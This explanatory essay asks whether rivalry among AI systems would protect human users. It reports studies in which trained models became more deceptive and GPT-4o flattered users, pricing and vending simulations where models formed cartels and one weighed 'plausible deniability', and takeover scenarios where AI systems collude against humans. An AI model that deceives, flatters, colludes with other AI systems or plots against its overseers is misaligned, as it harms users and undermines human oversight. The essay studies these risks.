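| | Everyone gets drug A | Everyone gets the right drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 5 | 10 |
| A's model | 20 | 17.5 |
| B's model | 5 | 17.5 |

A's model loses 2.5 if the doctor learns the truth, so it would not reveal the truth. B's model gains 12.5, so it would. Their average gain is 5, the same as the patient's. Whenever the condition holds exactly, the AI systems' weighted average gain from honesty equals the user's. If she would gain from the truth, at least one system must therefore gain by telling her, so she cannot stay misled in equilibrium. If the weighted average of the systems' goals differs from hers by up to ε, she can lose at most 2ε.

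The proof assumes that the models care about patients at least a little. If they cared only about sales, their goals would average out to a constant that didn't depend on what happened to the patient. A doctor who chose between the drugs by tossing a coin would then give each company half the sales, and neither model would gain by saying which drug works. This is a serious limitation because the claim that AI systems would compete for humans is supposed to hold even if no system cares about them. People might be able to make up for a lack of concern with payments. If a hospital paid both models a bonus for every cure, whichever drug was responsible, both would gain from an informed doctor, but the hospital would need to be able to count the cures.

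### Three versions of the guarantee

The argument about the drugs assumes that honesty has the same effect whichever system is honest. Collina and colleagues' first theorem covers a user who talks to all the AI systems before she acts. If a perfectly aligned system could teach her which action is best, she will take that action whichever system teaches her. She then does as well in every equilibrium as she would with the aligned system, to within 2ε.

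The second theorem covers a less calculating user. After every message she honestly reports how good each option looks to her, and in the end she usually, but not always, picks the one that looks best. The theorem requires that her information and the AI systems' information largely overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. The guarantee is also weaker, because it is reduced to allow for her mistakes and for errors in her estimates. In the proof, those errors shrink very slowly. For a choice between two options and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to bring her estimates within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

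In the third version, the user tries all the AI systems and then deals only with the one that serves her best, as a company might test several models before signing a contract with one. This works without assuming anything about how much an aligned system could teach her. Any system can win her over by giving the advice an aligned system would give, so if she were doing badly, at least one system would gain by giving that advice. The systems then compete rather like firms in Bertrand competition, but by offering better advice instead of lower prices.

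In all three versions, the AI systems have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show why with the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who both know the truth. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor who ignored the defence would reveal nothing, since a judge with no information convicts everybody. If the defence lawyer ignored the prosecutor, they would vouch for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just credible enough for the judge to acquit.

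The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2, despite having heard from both sides. This result no longer holds once the prosecutor takes the defence into account, because revealing who is guilty would double the number of guilty people convicted. So asking two AI systems the same question may not help much if neither expects the user to ask the other.

### How close do real models come?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on existing language models. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini played an ordinary person with common sense and scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The researchers treated these scores as the user's goal. Another model then reworded the instructions 100 times, and the researchers treated each rewording as an AI system with a slightly different goal. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52% less error than the best single one. When the researchers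 instead used average human film ratings from the MovieLens dataset as the user's goal, the best mix had about 75% less error.

The weights matter, since a plain average of all 100 systems did badly, and on the films it was worse than the best single system. The best mixes used only about 18 systems for ETHICS and 26 for the films.

The researchers also used a dataset called OpinionQA to compare individual Americans' answers in opinion polls with those of nine language models. The best mix of models again came closer to the person's answers than any single model did, and adding models generally reduced the error. However, all of these tests measure average error, while the theorems require the error to be small in every case, including rare ones where a bad decision could be very harmful.

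It is also unclear how many AI systems people would need. Collina and colleagues consider developers who all aim for the user's goal and miss it at random. For a problem with 10 actions and 100 possible states of the world, 530 such systems are enough, by their formula, to come within 0.1 of the user's goal with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, but the formula gives little reason to expect that two or three would be. It also assumes that the misses are independent, but developers who train on similar data with similar methods probably make similar mistakes.

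Finally, the researchers simulated the version in which the user picks one system, with up to six systems whose goals came from small tables of numbers. Each system began with the advice that would suit it best if it had no rivals. The systems the user hadn't picked then took turns offering her something better, as long as the change also served their own goals. She always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and usually better. In most cases, going from one system to two was enough to improve her outcome significantly. The simulation calculated each system's best move exactly, so it doesn't show that real AI systems would find those moves.

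### Many users with different goals

A real AI system serves millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. It finds that a version of the guarantee holds for each user separately if an AI system can treat users differently, but that the guarantee can fail completely if every user gets the same treatment.

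In a rough version of their counterexample, two towns are looking for a place to dig a well, and AI systems A and B both know where the water is. A gains 1 if the first town finds water and 2 if the second town gives up. B gains 1 if the second town finds water and 2 if the first gives up. If A and B can only make public statements, both stay silent, so both towns give up and each system gets 2. If A announced the location, both towns would find water and A would get only 1.

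If A can send a private message, it tells the first town where to dig and gets 3. That leaves B with nothing, so B tells the second town. Both towns then have water, and A and B each end up with 1 instead of the 2 they got when they were silent. Private advice helps the towns here because it lets each AI system pursue a small gain that a public statement would have eliminated. With only one AI system, private messages could instead make it easier for that system to exploit each user in turn.

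When AI systems have to treat all users alike, Collina and colleagues can restore the guarantee with some further assumptions and a stricter condition, that each system's goal is a mix of the users' goals. In tests on polling data, with demographic groups as the users, the error was 30% to 40% larger under the stricter condition. Many individual models gave almost no weight to at least one group. Even under the stricter condition, one new user with unusual preferences can spoil the outcome for everyone else, which can't happen when systems tailor their advice to each user.

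### When every system wants the same thing

If one AI system wants u + b and another wants u − b, their average is the user's goal, u. If both also want the user to keep less of some resource, r, their goals become u + b − r and u − b − r, and the average is u − r. Changing the weights changes how much of b is left but doesn't remove r, and neither does adding more AI systems that share this bias. A third system that wanted u + 2r would bring the average back to u, so a system with the opposite bias can be more useful than another that shares the bias.

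The drug companies share such a bias, toward prescribing a drug, if some patients don't need one. Suppose that a patient with a mild illness scores 10 with rest and 8 with either drug, because of side effects, and that the doctor can't tell mild cases from serious ones. If half of the mild patients get each drug, each company's model scores 8 + 7.5 = 15.5 per mild patient. If either model recommended rest for these patients, it would score only 10. So both models leave rest out of their advice, even though each favors its own company's drug.

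A wish for land or energy has the same structure. If people give up a field, A and B each want it, and these wishes cancel out. But neither gains anything if people keep the field. Since almost any goal takes resources, AI systems with very different goals would probably share this bias toward people giving them up. Their advice would be least reliable on how much people should hand over, and agreement between two rivals on that question would give people little reason to believe them.

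The guarantee no longer applies when the condition fails, but competition may still help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports in its conference abstract that competition in simulations did not always improve the user's outcome in such cases. How much it helps may depend largely on how people buy. Suppose the doctor will use only one company's model. B's model could win the contract by recommending rest to one mild patient in ten and drug B to the other nine. Mild patients would average 8.2 instead of 8, and B's model would score 21.7 instead of 15.5, as long as serious cases were common enough for the doctor to keep following its advice.

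A's model could then recommend rest to two in ten mild patients and drug A to the other eight, and so on until every mild patient rested. Both models would then score only 10 per mild patient, well below their starting scores. So competition over b can gradually reduce r, but A and B would both do better if neither made the first concession, so they have a strong reason to collude.

### A user who understands and decides

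The theorems also assume that each AI system commits to a way of talking to users, and that the user knows, before she relies on any of them, how well each would serve her. These assumptions fairly describe a model that a company trains once at great expense and then leaves unchanged. They fit less well if the system keeps learning, or if it behaves well during testing and differently afterwards.

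The user must also draw the right conclusions from everything she hears. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized." They note that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler games, so real AI systems and users might never reach one.

The user's own action also has to decide the outcome. B's model tells the doctor the truth because the doctor writes the prescription. If A could take the town's dam without asking, nobody would gain much by telling the town what the dam was worth.

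### Training a model to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows what can happen when the people choosing can't check what they hear. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

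The table compares the trained models with the same models before training. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found false or misleading claims in the text.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
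| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, deception rose along with the win rate, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed a report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing to 80. Populist language also increased in campaign statements, as did encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts.

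The effect varies a lot. Deception rose by 14% in relative terms in Llama's sales pitches, which is only about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, and nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts. The abstract pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%.

It is also doubtful that deception won over the audience. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive while sales barely changed, and Llama's posts became more popular while the disinformation in them fell. The training may have favoured vivid and specific claims, whether or not they were true. In a separate test, though, real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

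The simulated customers saw only the two pitches and never received the watch case, so they couldn't return it or warn anyone else. No rival could point out that the silicone was made up, because both pitches came from the same model. The experiment therefore leaves out the main force in Collina and colleagues' model, a competitor that gains by correcting false claims. It does show that training on people's choices alone can reward such claims.

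### Persuasion and flattery

A rival's correction helps only if people can follow the argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with a persuader and then rate it again. AI systems moved people about 13 points toward the position they argued for. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved them about 8 points, and members of the public moved them about 5. Of the people initially opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

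In another of their experiments, AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, and was more than three times as effective.

A persuasive argument can also be a good one, so this doesn't show that the AI systems were deceptive. But their advantage seems to have come largely from how much they wrote. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

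Each conversation involved only one persuader, so the results don't show what would happen if two equally persuasive AI systems argued opposite sides. Their effects might cancel out, but the listener might also have twice as many claims to check. A town comparing offers from A and B could reasonably limit each to a page and take a week to read them.

An AI system can also win approval by telling people what they like to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed some of their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that users who tried the model before its release had seemed to like it. Flattery can arise this way without anyone intending it. Users noticed it in this case, but it was crude and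 they could compare examples online. They might have missed subtler flattery.

### What people would have to check

In each of these cases, people chose between messages. Competition would reward better treatment only if people chose based on what happened to them afterwards, and the harder the AI systems competed, the better people's checks would have to be.

Suppose a town's permit is worth 50 to an AI system, and rivals have bid up the medical care they promise until it costs 40 to provide. A winner that keeps its promise makes 10. A winner that spends only 5 on care makes 45 if the town doesn't notice, and loses 5 if the town notices and cancels the permit. Cheating pays unless the town has at least a 70% chance of noticing. If a single AI system had won the permit by promising care that cost 21, it would make 29 by keeping its promise, and a 32% chance of noticing would be enough to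 deter it from cheating.

A deposit makes the town's job easier. If the winner has to deposit another 50, and loses that money when the town catches it cheating, a 35% chance of noticing is enough even at the higher bid.

A rival AI system could do some of the checking for the town. If A won the permit and then left the clinic half staffed, B would have an incentive to report it. B might also make a false report, so the town would need to be able to confirm it, but visiting a clinic is much easier than working out unaided where to look. For medical advice, a hospital could test each AI system on old cases whose outcomes the hospital already knows, without revealing which cases are tests.

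The town can't check some offers this way. It can see within a week whether the clinic has opened, but it may not learn whether A can safely run the power grid without human operators until the operators are gone. If B would also like to run the grid without them, B has little reason to object. The town therefore needs advice from someone who doesn't gain from the answer, such as its own engineers, and it would have to keep employing them even while A seemed to be doing the job well.

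## Would rival AI systems bid against each other or collude?

Even a town that can judge every offer gains little from a second bidder if the two collude to keep their offers low. They can't do this in a single round of Bertrand competition, but rivals usually meet again, so each can punish the other later for making a better offer now.

### How sellers keep prices high without an agreement

If the two sellers of medical advice both charge the monopoly price of 60, they split a profit of 1,600 a period, or 800 each. Suppose each charges 60 until anyone charges less, and from then on charges 20, the cost of an hour. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. A seller that cuts its price to 59 earns almost 1,600 in that period and nothing afterward.

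Whether the cut pays depends on how much the seller cares about later profits. If it values each period's profit at a fraction δ of the same profit one period earlier, keeping the price at 60 is worth 800 + 800δ + 800δ² + …, or 800/(1 − δ). This is at least 1,600 when δ is at least one half. With n equal sellers, each gets 1,600/n a period, and the condition is

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

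By this formula, more sellers can collude when the periods between price changes are shorter. A seller that discounts money by 10% a year and changes its price once a year has a δ of 0.9. If it changes its price every day, δ is about 0.9997, which is enough for more than 3,000 sellers to collude. AI systems can change prices much more often than once a day.

The calculation assumes that rivals notice a price cut immediately. If a cut stays secret for k periods, the cheat earns the whole 1,600 each period, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For two sellers with a δ of 0.9, cheating is profitable only if the secret lasts at least seven periods. Secret discounts therefore help buyers by making collusion harder to sustain.

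Meeting these conditions makes collusion possible but not certain. The same threat can support any price between 20 and 60, and two sellers that always charge 20 also have no reason to change. To collude, they must come to expect the same high price.

Bidders for a permit can collude by taking turns. Suppose a town auctions a permit every year, and the permit is worth 10 a year to both A and B. A makes a tiny bid in odd years while B stays out, and they swap roles in even years. If B bid in an odd year, it could take the permit for almost nothing and gain about 10, but it would lose all its later turns. If δ is the present value of 1 received a year later, those turns are worth 10δ/(1 − δ²), which is more than 10 when δ is above about 0.62.

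Frequent renewal helps a town get rid of a winner that breaks its promises, but it also makes it easier for bidders to collude. If A and B value each year at 0.9 of the year before, they can take turns winning annual auctions. If the town auctions a ten-year permit instead, each values the next auction at only 0.35 of the current one, which is too little to keep them taking turns.

### What it costs to break a cartel

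Buyers can pay a seller to betray the others. With two sellers and a δ of 0.9, each seller expects 8,000 from colluding and 1,600 from betraying once. Buyers must therefore offer more than 6,400, or eight periods of one seller's share. The table gives the smallest reward that would tempt a seller in other cases.

| Number of sellers | Reward if δ = 0.9 | Reward if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,400 | 78,400 |
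| 3 | 3,733 | 51,733 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 30,400 |
| 10 | 0 | 14,400 |

A larger cartel is cheaper to break because each member has less to lose. More patient members cost far more to tempt.

Buyers can often afford the reward. When the price falls from 60 to 20, their surplus rises by 2,400 a period, so they recover the 6,400 reward within three periods. But each buyer would like the others to pay, and the sellers may return to 60 after the reward is paid. If buyers paid again each time, A and B could take turns betraying each other to collect the rewards.

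Buyers who can act together can do better by offering one seller a long contract. Suppose they promise to buy only from A, at a price of 40, for eleven periods. Each period they would buy 60 hours and A would earn 1,200, worth about 8,230 in total. That is more than the 8,000 A expects from the cartel, even if A earns nothing afterwards. The buyers' surplus rises from 800 to 1,800 a period, and they don't need to raise any money in advance.

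### What pricing experiments have found

Economists first tested for this kind of collusion with fairly simple programs. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had identical programs set prices in a repeated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run payoff of each action. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Later researchers found that the result depends on details such as how the programs try out different prices and whether they are all alike.

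In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran a similar test with language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the design. Two copies of GPT-4 each set a price every period, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. One version of the instructions emphasised protecting profits, and another mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. The researchers compared prices in the last 50 periods with the competitive price and the monopoly price. Prices stayed above the competitive level under both versions, though the wording affected how high they went.

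Those sellers were identical, unlike many real ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They controlled patience by telling each seller how far ahead to look when maximising its profit. The sellers did not know the demand function and had to learn it from their own sales.

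| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The patient sellers wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to avoid destructive price wars. Unequal patience and unequal data both weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, but unequal ability did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Differences in ability may therefore not keep rival AI systems competing, since the rivals may become a leader and a follower instead.

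The results for larger groups are harder to interpret. Three sellers took longer than two to coordinate but ended up with higher prices, and five did not coordinate within the experiment. Five sufficiently patient sellers can collude in theory, so these five may have had trouble settling on a price rather than resisting the temptation to cut it. They might have succeeded with more time or a way to talk.

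Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A company can give its pricing agent such instructions, but an AI system with goals of its own might have no reason to follow them.

In another series of experiments, the information a model received made more difference than its instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The researchers first tested seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million periods, 25 pairings had reached prices close to cost.

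Language models could earn higher profits. When two of them saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price each period, they kept prices well above cost. When they received summaries of past results and chose a range of prices to use for the next 25 periods, prices fell towards cost. In some mixed pairs, one model kept its price high and the other learned to charge slightly less. The first then occasionally cut its price to win back some sales. Both models' prices stayed above cost without settling on one price.

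A town can partly control what bidders see. If it keeps offers sealed and doesn't publish the losing ones, a bidder will find it harder to tell whether its rival has raised an offer. But residents and rivals will also find it harder to check that the town chose the best offer.

### Cartels in simulated vending businesses

The sellers in those experiments could only signal through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, lets the sellers in its Vending-Bench Arena email, trade with and pay one another. Several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year.

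In an early 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. According to the fan site Claude World, it persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism reported that it wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five later rounds in which other models behaved differently. Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that would offer "plausible deniability". It still finished behind both rivals.

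In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Both models can therefore form cartels, but it is uncertain whether Fable 5 is more inclined to do so.

Keeping a cartel together was harder. In a round from July 2026, the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut the others, as a seller in Bertrand's model would.

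TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, another competitor, broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. So many broken truces suggest that the models kept making new ones instead of punishing a cheat forever. TechFeed lists final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi, so the model that broke the fewest truces also earned the least. With so few rounds, this could easily be a coincidence.

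The rules of the Arena encourage betrayal. The simulation ends after a year, so agents can break a deal near the end without being punished later. For at least one model, the instructions also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's own account of the tests. A model that wants to outrank its rivals has less reason to keep a deal that enriches all of them equally. AI systems that expected to deal with each other for decades, and cared only about their own results, would have more reason to keep one.

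The models also showed awareness that they might be in a simulation, and Fable 5 sometimes cited this to excuse its behaviour. Evidence from real markets is more limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors used them.

### Why AI systems might join against humans

A price cartel still needs customers. A more serious possibility is that AI systems would stop trading with humans and take what humans own.

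Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI systems to collude once they are capable enough. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city of sociopaths where a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, which benefits the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

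The objection applies to the reward of 6,400. A seller will betray its partner for that sum if the buyers can keep the money safe until they pay it. If the two sellers could seize the money together, offering it would give them another reason to cooperate with each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger of collusion would be greatest if people used untrustworthy AI systems to help build a superintelligence that really was on humanity's side. If the work succeeded, those systems would lose their chance to control the world's resources, so they would try hardest to collude just before it was finished. As in a repeated game nearing its last round, promises of future trade would give them less reason to cooperate with humans.

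To collude, AI systems with different goals would have to trust each other. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, describes several ways they could do so. One is by predicting each other's choices. If very capable systems all reason well, they may reason alike, so each could work out what another will do by considering what it would do in the other's position. They could then join a plot without exchanging messages, much as two criminals who know each other well can guess which alibi the other will give.

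Another way is for the systems to inspect each other's code. A and B could design a successor that gives equal weight to both their goals, check that it does, and hand it everything they own. Neither would then have to trust the other's promises about dividing the gains. Humans could not join this agreement, because people who can't tell what goals an AI system has can't check the successor's goals either.

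Ruthenis thinks these methods are plausible but unnecessary. His "common-sense" argument is that the powerful talk to each other more often and more easily than they talk to the weak. Suppose the town offers A a good deal for helping it against B. Before the town's next meeting with A, A and B may have met a hundred times. B hears about the offer and makes a better one, perhaps involving matters the town knows nothing about, so the town loses even if A and B don't like each other.

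This argument relies on less exotic technology than the others, but it also proves less. Frequent contact gives A and B more chances to find a deal, but it doesn't ensure that one exists. If both want the same land and neither can check what the other is building, they may talk constantly and still prepare to fight. The proposal to build a joint successor would solve that problem, but it assumes that AI systems can reliably read each other's goals, which nobody has shown. Ruthenis accepts that one system might try to sabotage the successor during construction.

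A commenter under Ruthenis's post objected that real software services often can't plot. An AI system might answer one request, such as checking a patient's treatment plan, and immediately lose all memory of it. It would have no information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching. Such a system couldn't punish a rival for breaking a truce, because it would have no record of the truce. But it also couldn't own property or bid for a permit, so people would gain this safety only by giving up on AI systems competing for them as independent bidders.

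### Why one of them might side with humans

Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can easily avoid collusion among AI systems that only answer questions. He returns to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish system.

Having more AI systems in a plot can make exposure more likely, because any of them might inform on the rest. Suppose each has a 10% chance of telling humans. If they decide independently, a plot of twenty systems has an 88% chance of exposure, while a plot of two has a 19% chance. If all twenty reason the same way and make the same decision, the chance falls to 10%. So Drexler's position depends on having many systems that really differ, while Ruthenis's argument from prediction depends on the systems being very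 much alike.

Even twenty different systems would not be enough to prevent collusion if none gained by informing on the others. Participants in a 2025 discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* disagreed about whether humans could make informing benefit an AI system. The post is about a reply by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to a scenario in which AI systems take over the world. One commenter asked why an AI faction would ally with other AI systems instead of with some group of humans, since a single faction that allied with humans could expose all the others.

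The commenter thought humans might even be the more reliable partners. Humans can make promises through courts they already want to preserve, while AI systems planning a takeover are preparing to lie and break the law, so their allies have little reason to trust them. The winners of revolutions often turn on each other for a similar reason. A few people, rather than all of humanity, might also be enough to fund a credible offer.

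How much humans would have to offer an AI system depends on what it wants. Suppose system A expects a joint takeover to have an 80% chance of success. Success would give it half of all resources, and failure would leave it with nothing. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to A, humans must offer it more than 40% of all resources. But if A could achieve 90% as much with 1% of all resources as with half, a guaranteed 1% is better for it than attempting the takeover. A small offer might therefore win over an AI system that wanted to prove a few theorems, but not one that wanted to fill space with solar panels.

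Other participants doubted that humans would make the offer. One put the chance below 50%, even if a large, credible offer would prevent a takeover. Humans might also be unable to tell which faction was telling the truth about the others. And AI systems might not need to rely on promises if each could arrange to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

Suppose any two of three parties, AI systems A and B and the humans, could defeat the third and divide everything. If A and B plan to take half each, the humans can offer A 60% and keep 40%. B, now left with nothing, can then offer the humans 50%. No division is stable in this model, because the party left out can always offer one of the winners a better deal, and humans are as attractive an ally as either AI.

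But if humans and A together could not defeat B, while A and B together could easily defeat humans, the human offer is worth nothing to A. Most of the argument about loyalty and trust matters only if human help could change the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of AI systems so capable that human help would not be enough. The commenter who favoured deals with humans was imagining a situation in which exposing a plot would still stop it.

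### Copies that act as one bidder

Many AI systems may be copies of one model, which makes it hard to count the actual rivals. Copies that share a goal have little reason to outbid each other, and a reward for informing on the others won't divide them unless the reward would advance that goal more than colluding would.

Today's copies don't always behave this way. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two short-sighted copies of the same model competed until the price was close to the competitive level. Each was instructed to maximise its own profit, so the copies had different goals. It is unclear whether copies would still compete if they got their goals from training, and therefore shared them, instead of from instructions.

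Sellers that are not copies of each other can also coordinate if they all take advice from the same system. In June 2026, drivers in California sued several petrol station companies, including Marathon and Circle K, over their use of a pricing system called Kalibrate. *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (Rico, 2026) reports the lawsuit's allegations that rival stations gave the system their costs and sales figures, and that it discouraged them from undercutting each other. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If they are true, drivers choosing between rival stations were comparing prices that the same system had helped to set.

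A town that wanted real competition might therefore accept only one bid from each AI developer and ask what advice each bidder relied on. It would still have to find out whether different developers' models had the same goals. The Arena helps little with this question, because in the July round the models knew they were dealing with other AI systems but saw only human names, so two copies of the same model would not have recognized each other.

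## What happened to weaker peoples and states that rival powers competed for?

Rival powers can make deals at a third party's expense even while they are fighting each other. A commenter in the online discussion *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, who also wrote the AI forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*, argues that European powers did this throughout the colonial period. They fought one another constantly, yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. The commenter imagines a Native American adviser who tells his people to sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power, and calls this advice disastrously wrong. The commenter expects rival AI systems to treat humans as those powers often treated their Native allies, competing fiercely but still making deals at humans' expense.

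The 2022 comment that started the debate drew the opposite lesson from history, that small states do better when more than one superpower courts them. Both commenters could be right, since this one mainly describes life during a rivalry and the other describes how it ends. Native American nations between France and Britain, and poor countries between the United States and the Soviet Union, experienced both the rivalry and its end.

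### What France and Britain wanted

The English and French empires both wanted beaver, whose wool European hatters made into felt. By the eighteenth century, most of that wool came from North America. According to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis, the English Hudson's Bay Company waited for Native traders at posts on the coast, while the French went inland and bought directly from the hunters.

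They also wanted allies, especially the Five Nations of the Iroquois, a strong military power on the frontier between New York and French Canada. Cadwallader Colden, New York's surveyor-general, published a history of the Five Nations in 1747. According to its title page, the book shows "the great Advantage of their Trade and Alliance" to Britain and the French attempts to win them away. A New York text from 1724, reprinted in Minnesota State's *French and the Fur Trade*, accused France of trying to enclose the British settlements and cut them off from the Indian trade.

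The two empires differed most over land. The French needed sites for forts and paid a kind of rent for them. According to American Heritage's *Pontiac’s War* (2026), they customarily gave the Great Lakes nations trade goods for permission to occupy the sites. British colonists wanted land to live on, and according to a Macmillan textbook, they had a reputation for flocking to new forts and displacing the people already there.

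### What the nations got

Native traders gained from the competition for furs, though it is hard to tell how much. When French traders moved into the Hudson Bay region in the late 1730s, the Hudson's Bay Company raised the price it paid. But the price of a beaver pelt in Britain also rose, from about 5 shillings in 1713 to about 16 in 1763, so the company might have paid more even without a rival.

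Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy*, studied the Hudson's Bay Company's accounts for its York Factory post from 1716 to 1770. As fur prices rose, Native traders bought more European goods and put more effort into the trade. A growing share of their spending went on tobacco, alcohol and other luxuries.

The higher prices that competition brought hunters also encouraged overhunting. York Factory took in about 34,300 beaver pelts a year from 1740 to 1743, soon after the French set up posts nearby, but only 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Carlos and Lewis's simulations suggest that beaver numbers fell to about half the level needed for the largest sustainable harvest. They attribute this partly to the prices hunters received and partly to hunting rights. If several groups can hunt the same beaver, a hunter who spares one may lose it to someone else.

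The historian Richard White calls the relationship that developed around the Great Lakes the "middle ground", a set of shared practices that grew partly out of creative misunderstandings. Blevins's *The Middle Ground*, a summary of White's 1991 book of the same name, lists weak state authority and a fairly even balance of power among the conditions for a middle ground. Deloria's *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway* (2018) explains that, in White's account, such arrangements break down when power shifts decisively to one side.

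### After France lost

According to a Lumen Learning textbook, many Native Americans saw the Seven Years' War as a chance to get more goods from both Britain and France. But Britain won, and in the treaty of 1763 France gave up its claims around the Great Lakes. The Native nations there lost bargaining power because they could no longer turn to the French if they disliked a British offer.

Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, cut off the gifts and restricted trade even though famine and disease were already affecting some Native towns. The historian Gregory Dowd traces the war that followed to British officers who refused to take on the diplomatic duties they had inherited from the French, according to *Redesigned Pontiac*, a review of his book in Commonplace.

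In 1763, nations across the region attacked the British posts and captured all but Detroit, Niagara and Fort Pitt. They also killed or captured about two thousand colonists. The British relieved the remaining forts. White (2012) writes in *Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground* that they "did not crush the rebellion but stymied it".

Britain then restored much of what Amherst had taken. The crown recalled him. William Johnson, its northern superintendent for Indian affairs, resumed the gifts because diplomacy cost less than war. Johnson also helped arrange a secret exemption from British law for the Great Lakes nations. In 1766 the Ottawa leader Pontiac told Johnson that if the British wanted to keep their posts, "we will expect to have proper returns from you."

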